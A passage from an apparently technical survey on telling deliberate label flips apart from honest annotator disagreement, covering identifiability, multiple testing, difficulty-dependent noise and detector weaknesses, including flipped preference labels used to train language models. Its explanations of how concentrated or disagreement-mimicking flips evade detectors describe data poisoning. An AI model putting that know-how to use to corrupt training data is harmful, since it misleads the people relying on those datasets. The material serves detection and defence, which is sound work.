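A standard way to prove a task impossible is to construct two situations that produce the same data. Diochnos calls this the method of induced distributions and applies it to an adversary who can change items as well as labels. That adversary can make two different rules fit the data equally well by corrupting one example in eleven, so no learner can guarantee an error rate below 10%.

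Radio engineers found the same limit when trying to detect faint transmissions. A simple detector measures the total energy on a channel and compares it with the background noise. Tandra and Sahai (2008), in *SNR Walls for Signal Detection*, showed that small uncertainties about the noise create a "wall", a signal-to-noise ratio below which a detector can't work reliably no matter how long it measures. *SNR Wall for Cooperative Spectrum Sensing Using Generalized Energy Detector* (2017) derives such walls for groups of receivers that pool their results, so pooling does not remove the problem.

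A trusted sample reduces the uncertainty but has to be large. At e = 25%, estimating the honest rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 7,200 trusted labels. Detecting 1% blind flips at the error rates used above takes about 65,000 trusted labels, even with unlimited suspect labels. If the trusted and suspect samples are the same size, each needs about 130,000 labels. The trusted labels must also come from the same kind of items and working conditions, or a gap like the one between CIFAR-10H and CIFAR-10N would look like a large attack.

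The alternative is to estimate e from the suspect data. Diochnos describes a method that works even with one label per item, if the noise is random and one of the candidate classifiers is perfectly correct. That classifier will disagree with the labels as often as the labels are wrong, apart from sampling error. The algorithm first guesses that the noise rate is at most 25%, then 37.5%, then 43.75% and so on, drawing a larger sample each time. It stops when the best classifier's disagreement rate falls safely below the guessed limit. But that limit covers all wrong labels, including the flips, so it can't serve as a baseline for honest errors.

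### What repeated labels can identify

Several labels per item give an analyst more information than one. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, describe items that receive the label "yes" 70% of the time. With only one label per item, an analyst can't tell whether the right answer is always yes and annotators get it wrong 30% of the time, or whether the right answer is yes for only 70% of the items and annotators mislabel 10% of the yeses and about 23% of the noes.

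Liu and colleagues prove that three independent labels per item are enough to identify the item's error rates, and that two are not. Their proof requires the labels to be informative, which for two classes means that the label has to depend at least somewhat on the true class. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, drop that requirement and find that C classes need 2C − 1 labels per item, which is again three for two classes but 19 for ten. Both results assume unlimited data. Three labels on a single item give a very poor estimate of its error rate, so in practice an analyst has to combine items that share the same rates. Nguyen and colleagues do something like this when they generate extra labels for an item from those of its nearest neighbours.

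For two classes, a little algebra shows how three annotators make the difference. If annotators i and j have error rates pᵢ and pⱼ and err independently, they agree with probability

qᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ)

which rearranges to 2qᵢⱼ − 1 = (1 − 2pᵢ)(1 − 2pⱼ). Two annotators give one equation with two unknowns. Three annotators form three pairs, and the equations can be solved:

(1 − 2p₁)² = (2q₁₂ − 1)(2q₁₃ − 1) / (2q₂₃ − 1)

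If everyone is right more often than not, taking the positive square root gives the first annotator's error rate, and the other two annotators' rates follow in the same way. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) uses these agreement rates to compute confidence intervals for each worker's error rate, assuming that no worker is malicious.

That assumption matters a lot here. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara all have honest error rates of 15%, but Cara also flips 20% of her labels blindly. Ann and Ben agree on 74.5% of items, and each agrees with Cara on 64.7%. The equations correctly give Cara an error rate of 29%. But the agreement rates would be the same if Cara were honest and made errors 29% of the time because she found the task harder. If an annotator's honest error rate is p, blind flips at rate f multiply 1 − 2p by 1 − 2f, and we can recover only the product from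 agreement data.

Statisticians meet a general form of this problem in mixture proportion estimation. An observed distribution F is a blend of a known distribution H and an unknown one G:

F = (1 − κ)G + κH

Let F be the distribution of the observed labels, a mixture of honest labels with distribution H and contaminating labels with distribution G, and let κ be the honest share. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) explains that the data do not determine κ unless the analyst assumes something about G, because part of G may look just like H. The data determine only the largest possible κ, which *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) gives as the smallest value that the ratio of F to H takes anywhere.

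For example, suppose the known honest rate is 25% and the observed rate is 26%. Agreeing labels are then 74/75 as common as they should be, so at most 98.7% of the labels can come from the honest source, and at least 1.3% come from somewhere else. If all of those deviate, the attacker changed only 1% of the labels, because a quarter of the labels they replaced would have deviated anyway. That 1% assumes directed flips and is only a minimum. Blind flips would need a rate of 2% to produce the same excess, and an attacker who reversed equal numbers of agreeing and deviating labels would produce no excess.

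The usual extra assumption, called irreducibility, is that G contains no component that looks like H. This is plausible for a crude attack, such as always entering a deviating label, but fails if the attacker imitates honest disagreement.

### One annotator among 200

Suppose the analyst wants to identify the saboteurs among the same 200 annotators with 500 labels each, and every honest annotator still deviates at the same known rate. If the analyst tests each annotator with a 5% false alarm rate, about ten people would be accused even if everyone were honest. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each honest annotator then has a 0.025% chance of being falsely accused, and the chance of accusing even one honest person stays at or below 5%. But the threshold for an accusation rises from 1.645 to about 3.48 standard deviations above the expected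 count.

At e = 25%, an honest annotator deviates on about 125 of 500 items, with a standard deviation of just under 10, and the test flags an annotator at about 159 deviations. A saboteur who averages about 172 deviations is caught 90% of the time. That is 47 more than the honest average. Each blind flip adds half a deviation on average, so reaching 172 takes about 95 blind flips, or 19% of the saboteur's labels. At e = 5%, flipping about 6% of the labels gives the same detection rate. Below these rates, a saboteur has a good chance of going unnoticed in this test.

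*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) studies a company that checks an annotator against an expert and records only whether the two agree on each item. With only that information, the best possible test is a cut-off on the average agreement, so a cleverer formula would not help. The paper also derives a limit that applies to any test, and attributes the underlying difficulty to honest differences in annotators' preferences.

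Such differences make flips much harder to detect. Suppose honest annotators' own rates follow a bell curve centered on 25%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The standard deviation of their observed rates rises from 1.9 points to 5.4, and the alarm threshold has to rise from 159 deviating labels to about 218. The test now reliably catches blind flippers only if they flip more than about 43% of their labels. Flipping 50% would turn the labels into coin tosses, so the test finds little blind flipping except near-random answering. For directed flips, the threshold is about 26%. Collecting more labels from each person doesn't help much, because the analyst would only learn more precisely how much honest people differ. Even with unlimited labels, the threshold for blind flips would be about 38%.

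The cut-off used to remove workers in *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) would have missed a saboteur who flipped one label in five. The project had eight workers label each Reddit post as for Brexit, against it or neither. Agreement in the first two large batches was 0.746 and 0.710, below the expected 0.80, and a manual check found prolific workers who were not reading the posts. The researchers removed anyone who matched the majority of the other seven workers less than 25% of the time. After others relabelled the posts, agreement rose to 0.866 and 0.908. Someone guessing evenly among three labels would match about a third of the time, so the rule mainly caught people who did worse than guessing. The paper calls them malicious, though it describes people trying to earn money quickly.

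Bonferroni is strict because it guards against even one false accusation. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of accusations that are false. The analyst ranks annotators from most to least suspicious by p-value, which is the probability that an honest annotator would have a record at least that bad. With 200 annotators and a 5% limit, the person ranked k-th passes if their p-value is below k × 0.025%. The analyst finds the least suspicious person who passes, then accuses that person and everyone ranked as more suspicious. The test is therefore more lenient when many people look suspicious, which helps when there are many saboteurs, but a few of the accused may be honest.

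An analyst who only needs to know whether the workforce contains saboteurs can do better than either method. Suppose all honest annotators again share a rate of 25%, and ten of the 200 each flip 10% of their labels blindly. The Bonferroni test catches about two of the ten. The total number of deviations is less than two standard deviations above the average for an honest workforce, which is weak evidence. But only about two people in an honest workforce should have a p-value below 1%, and here seven or eight do. Higher criticism measures this surplus at every cut-off, in standard deviations, and uses the largest. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* applies the method to problems of this kind and finds it consistently better than Bonferroni at detecting that contamination exists, though it doesn't identify the contaminated cases.

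*Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) states the general problem as deciding whether every score comes from a distribution F or a small share ε comes from another distribution G. Cai and Wu worked out in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (2012) how rare and how weak the contamination can be before every test fails. They also showed that, under mild conditions, higher criticism succeeds wherever any test can, and does not require ε or G as inputs. These guarantees apply to very large numbers of scores and require the analyst to know F, which here means knowing how honest annotators vary. This is the same baseline problem as before.

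The usual way around this is to learn F from the annotators under suspicion. The analyst fits a bell curve to the bulk of their scores and treats the extremes as suspects. If there are many saboteurs, however, their scores distort the curve. A curve that is too wide hides them, and one that is too narrow or off-centre leads to false accusations. In *False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution*, Roquain and Verzelen (2019) studied when a learned curve can perform as well as the true one. They assumed that honest scores follow a bell curve of unknown centre and width, while outliers can take any form. They found that, with n scores, a learned curve can match the true curve's performance and still control false accusations only if the number of outliers is of a smaller order than n/log n. They suggest caution once outliers make up something like 10% of the data, or about 20 saboteurs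 among the 200 annotators. They also had to assume that more than half of the scores are honest, since otherwise the data would not show which group is honest.

### One label

For individual labels, the calculation is Bayes' rule. With blind flips, a deviating label is either an agreeing label that someone flipped, with probability δ(1 − e), or an honest deviation that nobody touched, with probability (1 − δ)e. The chance that it is a flip is therefore

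δ(1 − e) / [δ(1 − e) + (1 − δ)e]

If 1% of labels are blind flips, this gives:

| Honest deviation rate | Chance that a deviating label is a flip |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 16% |
| 25% | 3% |
| 50% | 1% |

When e is 50%, a deviation is no evidence of a flip, and the chance stays at the original 1%. A deviation multiplies the odds of a flip by (1 − e)/e, which is 99 in the first row but only 3 in the third. Unlike the noise floor, this figure doesn't improve as the dataset grows. Even if we established beyond doubt from a million labels that 1% of them are flips, a deviation on an item with e = 25% would still be honest 97 times out of 100.

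Directed flips improve the odds only slightly. The chance becomes δ/(e + δ), which is about 4% at e = 25%.

Blind flips can also turn a deviation into agreement. At e = 25%, a quarter of them do, and the resulting labels look ordinary. A detector that considers only deviating labels can therefore catch at most 75% of blind flips, even if it marks every deviation in the dataset.

Knowing who supplied a label helps only somewhat in telling whether it was flipped. Suppose an analyst knows that one annotator blindly flips 20% of their labels, in a task where e is 25%. A deviating label from this annotator has a 43% chance of being a flip, so it is still more likely to be honest. Discarding all of the annotator's work may be sensible, but reversing the deviating labels would not recover the honest ones, because most of the reversals would be wrong.

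The same arithmetic applies to intrusion detection. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate limits what a detector can achieve, because real intrusions are so rare among the events it examines. If 1% of labels are flipped, a detector with 90% recall needs a false positive rate below about 0.9% for half of the labels it marks to be flips, and below 0.1% for nine in ten to be flips. A detector that simply marks deviations has a false positive rate equal to e, so it needs other evidence to get near these rates unless honest deviations are very rare.

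More labels on the same item can provide such evidence, for instance when several saboteurs push the same disputed items towards one answer. Mukherjee, Pillai and Lin (2013) analysed a version of this problem in *Hypothesis testing for high-dimensional sparse binary regression*. They considered many groups of yes-or-no observations. In a normal group each observation is a fair coin toss, but a few contaminated groups may lean towards yes or no. With one observation per group, no test can detect the contamination, however strong the lean. If fewer than roughly the square root of the total number of groups are contaminated, the number of observations per group must be at least on the order of the logarithm of the number of groups for any test to work. For 100,000 coin-toss items, the natural logarithm is about 11.5, so three or five labels each are probably too few, though the theory doesn't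 give the exact multiplier.

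## How should a detector treat noise that varies across the data?

Most of the calculations above used the same honest deviation rate for every item. In real data the rate e(x) varies between items, as in Massart noise, and can also vary between classes and annotators. Many detectors ignore this variation. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, write the standard rule as S ≥ τ, where S is a label's suspicion score and τ is a single threshold for the whole dataset.

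### One threshold, two kinds of item

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 items with one label each. Honest annotators disagree with an expert's answer 2% of the time on the easy items, which make up 80% of the dataset, and 40% of the time on the hard items, which make up the other 20%. An attacker blindly flips 1% of the labels in each group.

| | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 80,000 | 20,000 |
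| Flips | 800 | 200 |
| Flips that deviate | 784 | 120 |
| Honest labels that deviate | 1,584 | 7,920 |
| Chance that a deviating label is a flip | 33% | 1.5% |

A detector that marks every deviation produces 9,504 false positives. Of these, 7,920 are on hard items, where it catches only 120 flips. Ignoring the hard items would avoid 83% of the false positives but lose 13% of the flips it catches.

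Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each item now has ten labels, and the detector marks an item when at least two of them deviate. It will mark 1.6% of the untouched easy items and 95% of the untouched hard ones. Raising the threshold to eight lowers the figure for hard items to 1.2%. But the detector will then miss an easy item on which an attacker has flipped seven labels, if the other three agree with the expert.

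*A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets* (2026) scores each handwriting transcription by the share of characters on which a text-recognition model differs from the human transcription. Correct transcriptions mostly scored low and wrong ones high, but correct transcriptions of difficult handwriting scored in between and overlapped with the wrong ones. Thresholds of 0.7 and above flagged few correct transcriptions but found less than 30% of the errors. Lower thresholds found more errors but also flagged more of the correct transcriptions of difficult handwriting.

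Some detectors choose the threshold τ from the data. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) relabels a random sample of images with an invented, meaningless class, such as "other lesions" in a set of skin photographs, and uses their average score as the threshold. This adapts the threshold to each dataset and model, but it is still the same for easy and hard images. The planted errors are also cruder than flips to a plausible neighbouring class.

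### Testing the whole dataset

Hard items also make it more difficult to tell whether anyone has attacked the dataset at all. In the two-group example, 9.6% of labels deviate without an attack, and the blind flips raise this to 10.4%. At the same 5% false alarm rate and 90% power, a test that pools all the labels needs about 11,800 of them to detect the attack. The hard items contribute 83% of the honest deviations but only 5% of the increase, so they mostly add noise.

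Knowing how many hard items the sample contains reduces the requirement to about 8,800 labels, because a chance surplus of hard items can no longer be mistaken for an attack. Testing only the easy items reduces it much further. The attack raises their deviation rate from 2% to 2.96%, which takes about 2,200 easy labels to detect, and a dataset of about 2,700 labels contains that many.

Dropping the hard items is a crude form of weighting. When flips are blind and rare, the most sensitive test gives each item the weight

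w = (1 − 2e) / (e(1 − e))

The numerator is the expected number of extra deviations per blind flip, and the denominator is the variance of an honest label. The analyst sums w(d − e) over all labels, where d is 1 for a deviation and 0 otherwise, and divides by the square root of the sum of w²e(1 − e). If every annotator is honest, the result roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so the detector raises an alarm when it exceeds 1.645.

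A deviation has a weight of 49 on an easy item and 0.83 on a hard one. The weight would be about 9 at e = 10% and zero at e = 50%. Including the hard items, properly weighted, saves only about three labels out of 2,700, so in this example the analyst might as well leave them out. For directed flips, the weight is 1/(e(1 − e)), and the ratio of the easy-item weight to the hard-item weight drops from 59 to 12.

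Both versions depend heavily on knowing the honest rate for easy items. If that rate is 2.96% instead of 2%, an honest workforce will look exactly like this attack. Excluding the hard items also leaves them unguarded against an attacker who flips only those.

### From a deviation to an accusation

The same correction works for smaller sets of labels. The detector first subtracts the expected deviation from the observed one. A deviating label scores 0.98 on an easy item and 0.60 on a hard one, and an agreeing label scores −0.02 or −0.40. Honest scores average zero on both kinds of item, so a batch doesn't look suspicious just because it is difficult. For example, a batch of 1,000 labels, half of them on hard items, should contain about 210 honest deviations. An analyst who expected the overall rate of 9.6% would see an excess of 12 standard deviations and suspect sabotage.

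To compare individual labels, the analyst can also divide each score by its standard deviation under honest labeling, √(e(1 − e)). A deviating label then scores 7.0 on an easy item and 1.2 on a hard one.

The detector should then use a separate cut-off for each class or difficulty group. With ten labels per item, flagging easy items at two or more deviating labels and hard items at eight or more keeps the false positive rate below 2% in both groups. Each group needs its own trusted labels to estimate its rate of honest deviations. Estimating that rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 750 labels for the easy group and 9,200 for the hard group. Since hard items provide little evidence of blind flips, most of a limited budget should go to the easy ones.

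Most accusations can be false even when the false positive rate is low, so the last step is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of accusations that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, described above for annotators, can do this for labels if each label has a p-value. In 2023, Yu, Ma and Liu applied it to label errors. Their method, BHN, tests each label as a separate hypothesis, with the help of a small set of clean labels. On CIFAR-10, it improved the false discovery rate by 28.48% over earlier methods.

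Conformal p-values are a convenient way to get from scores to tests. The analyst scores n trusted labels and then counts how many of them look at least as suspicious as the label being tested:

p = (1 + number of trusted labels with an equal or higher score) / (n + 1)

Comparing suspect labels with trusted ones works with any score, even one from a poor model, as long as the trusted labels and the honest labels among the suspects come from the same distribution. The comparison should use trusted labels from the same group to account for differences in difficulty.

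*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) points out that with n trusted labels, p can never fall below 1/(n + 1). Suppose the analyst wants to flag 500 of the 80,000 easy labels, with at most 5% of the flags expected to be false. The 500th-smallest p-value must then be no higher than 500 × 0.05 / 80,000, or about 0.0003, which requires about 3,200 trusted labels on easy items.

The procedure also can't make up for weak evidence. If the only score is whether a label deviates, every deviation on an easy item has a p-value of about 0.02. Two-thirds of those deviations are honest, so a detector that must keep the share of false accusations below 5% would make no accusations. Suppose instead that a score based on the item's content passed its cut-off for 60% of the flips on easy items and for one honest label in 4,000. The detector would mark 480 flips and about 20 honest labels,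 so 4% of its accusations would be false.

### What the guarantee covers

*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) stresses that false discovery control limits the average proportion of false discoveries. A detector that makes no false accusations in 19 datasets and only false accusations in a twentieth still averages 5%. The paper develops bounds on the actual proportion, which is closer to what someone investigating a single dataset needs.

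A detector can also meet a guarantee for the whole dataset while doing badly on one group. Suppose it flags 950 labels on easy items, of which 10 are honest, and 50 on hard items, of which 40 are honest. Only 5% of all flagged labels are honest, but 80% of those on hard items are. Applying the procedure separately to each group would prevent this, although the detector might then flag no labels on hard items.

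*Knockoffs-SPR* (Wang, Fu and Sun, 2023) limits a different share, the expected share of wrong labels among the items it keeps. It predicts each label from a network's features and gives every item its own correction term. Items that need a large correction are probably mislabelled. The method then repeats the fit with permuted labels and uses the comparison to limit the share of wrong labels.

That is a sensible aim for training a model, but it does not protect honest annotators. In the two-group example, discarding every label on a hard item would meet a 5% target, since only 3% of the remaining labels would deviate, but it would throw out 19,800 honest labels to remove 200 flips. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) controls a similar share for labels that AI models assign, using conformal p-values to decide which ones to accept. If such a method rejects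 a label, that is not evidence that someone flipped it deliberately.

### Estimating e(x)

All these corrections assume that the analyst knows how often honest annotators deviate on each item. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) explains why these rates are much harder to estimate than rates for each class. With ten classes, a table of 100 numbers describes how often items from each class receive each label. If the noise also depends on the item, each of those numbers becomes a function of the entire image or text.

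Three kinds of evidence can help.

| Evidence | What it needs | When it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Other annotators' labels on the same item | Several independent labels per item, mostly from honest people | Saboteurs label the same items, or there are too few labels |
| A model that reads the content | Training labels the attacker couldn't reach, and difficulty that shows in the content | The model finds different items hard than people do, or learns from the suspect labels |
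| A trusted sample | Honest labels on similar items under similar working conditions | Groups are too small, conditions differ, or flips have got into the sample |

Other annotators' labels are the most direct evidence. As shown earlier, identifying an item's error rates takes at least three labels, but Liu and colleagues explain that additional assumptions can reduce that number. One such assumption is that similar items have similar noise. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) compares an item's label with those of its two nearest neighbours, so that three items with one label each stand in for one item with three labels. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (2022), by Cheng, Liu and colleagues, likewise assumes that the closer two items are, the more alike their error rates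 will be, and supports this with evidence that people tend to mislabel similar-looking items in similar ways. *InstanT* (2023) takes the idea further and concludes that more than three labelled examples per class are enough. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with classes whose items differ widely in difficulty.

A content model can produce an estimate for an item with a single label, but the results described earlier, from Singh and Pakrashi for images and from Chew and colleagues for text, were discouraging. Annotators could also report how confident they are in each label, the kind of extra information that *Confidence Scores* relies on. But a saboteur could report low confidence with each flip, which would make it look like an honest mistake.

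A trusted sample avoids most of these problems, but it has to be collected and can contain flips of its own. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) shows that contamination usually makes conformal tests too cautious. For example, a label that looks worse than all 999 labels in an honest reference set gets a p-value of 0.001. If ten of the 999 were instead flips that looked even worse, its p-value would rise to 0.011.

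Automatically deleting the most suspicious reference labels increases false alarms, because some of them are honest labels on hard items. Without them, honest labels in the suspect data look more unusual than they are. Bashari and colleagues instead use a small labelling budget to check the suspicious reference points, and remove only those that turn out to be outliers.

### When an attack looks like difficulty

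The worst mistake is to estimate difficulty from the suspect labels. Suppose the attacker in the two-group example still flips 1,000 labels, but now they are 40% of a cluster of 2,500 similar easy items. Honest annotators would deviate on about 50 of these items, but the cluster now has about 1,010 deviations, which is 137 standard deviations more than expected.

An analyst who knew the honest rate would easily notice the excess deviations in the cluster. But an analyst who estimates e(x) from labels on neighbouring items will find a deviation rate of 40.4% there, almost the same as on the hard items. The expected number of deviations then equals the observed number, and the excess disappears. A stronger attack raises the estimated rate, so the detector treats more disagreement as honest. Assuming that similar items have similar noise makes this worse, because a concentrated attack satisfies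 that assumption perfectly.

Several labels per item don't prevent the problem if saboteurs share items. Suppose five people label each item, and the analyst judges one deviating label by the other four, knowing that 80% of items are easy:

| Deviations among the other four labels | Estimated e(x) | How much a deviation multiplies the odds of a flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 29 |
| 1 | 22% | 3.5 |
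| 2 | 39% | 1.6 |

A lone saboteur's flip on an easy item usually falls in the first row. If a second saboteur flips the same item, the two flips together look like honest disagreement, and the evidence against each falls by a factor of eight. A third saboteur flipping the item removes most of the remaining evidence.

Honest mistakes can cause the same failure. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited a collection of 400,000 scanned documents that researchers use to test document classifiers. Seven student volunteers spent about two years checking every label against written criteria. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, but the rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31% for letters. The mistakes also followed a pattern, since 84% of the letters that the reviewers moved to another category were really memos.

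Larson and Leach then tried confident learning, which looks for wrong labels by comparing them with the predictions of a model trained on the same dataset. It sets a separate cut-off for each class, equal to the model's average confidence in that class on items with that label. The reviewers had judged 11.8% of labels in the test documents wrong or uncertain. The method estimated an error rate of 2% to 6%, depending on the model, and found 10.5% to 22.8% of the bad labels.

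Reviewers rejected or doubted 30.7% of the labels on letters and 6.3% of those on presentations, but confident learning marked 5.6% of letters and 9.0% of presentations. The models had learned to classify many memos as letters, so their predictions matched the wrong labels. This happened even on documents they had not trained on, because the training and test data contained the same errors. The most accurate of the 11 models found the smallest share of bad labels.

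The errors in this dataset came from categories that its creators never defined, not from an attack. But an attacker who consistently relabelled one kind of document could produce the same pattern. Class-specific cut-offs would not expose the attack, because they would be calculated from the same bad labels.

### Limiting the excuse

A detector should estimate difficulty from something the attacker can't change. The simplest source is a separate group of annotators. If two suppliers label overlapping sets of items, the labels from one can provide the expected deviation rate for the other, as long as the same attacker hasn't compromised both. A model can also estimate this rate from an item's content if it learns difficulty from trusted labels on other items.

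For preference data, the separate group could judge how close each comparison is without choosing a winner. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) ask which of two preferences is stronger, such as whether the gap between replies A and B is larger than the gap between C and D. They use the answers to train language models, but the answers could also rank comparisons by difficulty. A flip on a comparison with a large gap would then be hard to explain as honest disagreement. The ranking doesn't provide deviation rates, so the analyst would still need trusted labels at several points along it.

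Independent estimates will sometimes be wrong, so the analyst may want to let the suspect labels adjust them a little. A cap limits the damage:

excused rate = min(rate estimated from the suspect labels, cap from independent evidence)

Suppose a trusted content model estimates an honest rate of 2% in the attacked cluster, and the analyst sets the cap at 5% to allow for error. Honest disagreement can then account for at most 125 of the 1,010 deviations, which leaves 885 unexplained. A similar idea appears in conformal prediction, which attaches error guarantees to a model's outputs. Einbinder et al. (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction*, show that the guarantee usually still holds when label noise makes the data more variable. They can correct the method for adversarial noise if the noise has a known maximum size.

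Caps can also lead to false accusations. If the content model has overlooked a real ambiguity, 2,500 honest labels with a deviation rate of 40% will leave nearly as many deviations unexplained as the attack did. Relabelling a few items can distinguish such ambiguity from an attack. For example, trusted annotators could relabel 20 items from the cluster, one label each, and the analyst could treat the cluster as hard if at least three of the new labels deviate. If the true honest deviation rate is either 2% or 40%, this rule gives the right answer more than 99% of the time. It also requires far fewer trusted labels than estimating every item's difficulty in advance.

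A detector can also cap total disagreement. If a trusted sample shows that honest annotators deviate on 9.6% of labels overall, then about 9,600 of the 100,000 labels should deviate. The concentrated attack raises the total to about 10,560, roughly ten standard deviations above the expected number, regardless of how the analyst divided the items into easy and hard. The excess shows that someone may have attacked the dataset, but not where.

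### Models and benchmarks of item-dependent noise

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, put item-dependent flips into the training of language models. In their model, an annotator first forms an honest preference, and then a separate process may reverse the label. Let p be the probability that an honest annotator would prefer the recorded winner, and let ε be the probability of a flip on that item. The probability of the recorded label is

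(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

Honest disagreement stays in p and ε contains only flips, so the two are separated as a detector needs. Xu and colleagues estimate ε from the length of the two replies, how well the language model predicts them, and the difference in quality it estimates between them. Training alternates between updating the flip estimates and updating the language model. A pair with an estimated ε of 50% has no influence on the language model, and above 50% the method trains the model towards the opposite preference.

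They tested this by simulating flips. A randomly initialised formula assigned each pair a flip probability based on its features, and they reversed the label if that probability reached 80%. With 40% of labels flipped in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, a small language model trained by their method ranked 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 54.1% for the best competing method. Their method did slightly worse with only 10% of labels flipped, at 67.2%, perhaps because a pattern that covers more of the data is easier to learn. On a second dataset, with 40% of labels flipped, the scores were 98.8% and 62.0%.

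These are large gains, but the simulation was favourable to the method. The simulated flips followed a logistic formula based on the items' features, and the method also estimates flips with a logistic formula, although the experimenters restricted it to length-based features. Xu and colleagues name malicious label changes as one possible cause of flips, but they didn't test an adversary who chooses flips to avoid detection.

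Their model also has the identification problem described earlier. For example, a recorded preference of 70% could mean that honest annotators split 70 to 30, or that they split 90 to 10 and an attacker flipped a quarter of the labels. The features help only if flips depend on them differently than honest opinion does. Xu and colleagues prove that their flip estimates converge quickly, but the proof assumes that the honest preferences are already known. The model also uses the same flip probability whichever reply wins, so it can't represent an attacker who flips labels only when, say, a cautious reply beats a reckless one.

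Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, built a set of test datasets called CILN. They degrade each item in a known way, such as blurring an image or deleting values from a table. Reducing the contrast in a photograph of a dog, for example, can leave a dark shape that looks like a cat. They then have several classifiers label the degraded item and use one classifier's answer, chosen at random, as the noisy label. The 90 settings cover small photographs, handwritten digits and census-style records. Mild corruptions of CIFAR-10 images produced label distributions closer to the human ones in CIFAR-10H than those from an earlier benchmark.

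Two datasets with the same noise rate can differ greatly in difficulty. Islam and colleagues tested Co-Teaching, in which two networks each select the easiest-to-fit examples for the other to train on. It reached 65.8% accuracy on the earlier benchmark, where 48% of labels were wrong. On CILN, where adding random pixel noise to the images produced 49% wrong labels, it reached only 44.9%, even when it trained on the original images. Ordinary training, which doesn't select examples, fell only from 63.3% to 60.6%.

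This happened because the wrong labels were concentrated in one class. The share of images labelled "frog" rose by 22 percentage points, and only about a quarter of those images showed frogs. So many consistent mistakes were easy to learn, and Co-Teaching kept them. Larson and Leach's models failed on letters and memos in much the same way.

CILN doesn't test an adversary either. Its classifiers make mistakes because the input is damaged, so nobody chooses the errors or tries to hide them. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) specifies an attacker who may change any labels, up to a fixed share below one half. The attacker sees the training set and has a model trained on clean data. One of the tested attacks targets the examples on which this model's confidence is least stable. The defender can drop or reweight examples but has no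 trusted labels. Attackers who know the defender's own scoring models, or who optimise their flips against the way those models train, remain untested.

That work measures damage to the trained model's accuracy, so it doesn't establish how many flips a detector would mistake for honest disagreement. CILN could help answer that question because it includes the correct label and the full distribution of the classifiers' votes for every item, which provide a known e(x). A researcher could add flips concentrated on a group of easy items, run the detector without giving it the known rates, and count how many of the flips it attributes to honest disagreement.

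## How well do detectors that examine single labels work?

When a dataset has one label per item and no record of who supplied it, a detector can only measure how badly the label fits the item's content. Four measures are common: disagreement with the labels of similar items, distance from the average item in the class, a trained model's loss, and confident learning.

All four calculate a score from the item, its recorded label and the rest of the dataset, so they can only rank labels by how clearly the items contradict them. They use no information about how a label came about, so an honest "dog" label and a flipped one on the same photograph get the same score.

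Suppose three photographs are all labelled "dog". The first clearly shows a dog. The second is blurry, and 40% of honest annotators would call it a dog and 60% a cat. The third clearly shows a cat, so its label is probably either a deliberate flip or an accidental error. A useful detector would rate the third label as much more suspicious than the second.

### Neighbours and class averages

To compare images, a detector first needs a measure of how alike they are. A neural network can provide one by turning each image into a list of numbers, called its features, so that similar images get similar lists. The neighbour test finds the k images with the most similar features and counts how many have a different label:

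d = (neighbours whose label differs) / k

For the clear cat labelled "dog", d is close to 1. The blurry photograph's neighbours are probably other blurry animals whose honest labels also split 60 to 40, so d averages 0.6 for a "dog" label. A rule that marks any label that differs from more than half of its 20 neighbours' labels would mark an honest "dog" on the blurry photograph about three times in four.

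Paudice and colleagues used this idea in 2018 to relabel suspicious points. An item took the most common label among its neighbours if that label's share reached a threshold. They trained simple classifiers on 100 examples at a time from three datasets (tumour measurements, handwritten ones and sevens, and spam), against an attacker who chose the most damaging flips one by one. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the error rate by 2.8 to 6. Relabelling brought it back to roughly its original level, but made the classifier slightly worse when there was no attack. They acknowledged that the method also relabels genuine points where the classes overlap, but expected this to affect both classes about equally. That may limit the harm to the classifier, but the method still overrules honest annotators on the items they disagree about most.

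The class-average test compares an image with whole classes instead of its neighbours. It averages the features of all images with the label c, which gives a typical "cat" or "dog", written μ(c). If f is the image's own features and y its recorded label, the score is

p = max over c of sim(f, μ(c)) − sim(f, μ(y))

where sim measures how closely two sets of features point in the same direction. The score is zero when the recorded class is the best match. Suppose the clear cat has a similarity of 0.80 to the average cat and 0.50 to the average dog. Its "dog" label then scores 0.30. For the blurry photograph the similarities might be 0.62 and 0.60, so an honest "dog" scores only 0.02.

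Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, found that about 92% of labels scored exactly zero on this test. An honest label that scored only 0.02 would therefore be among the most suspicious 8%.

### Loss and confident learning

A classifier gives each possible label a probability. Its loss on an item is

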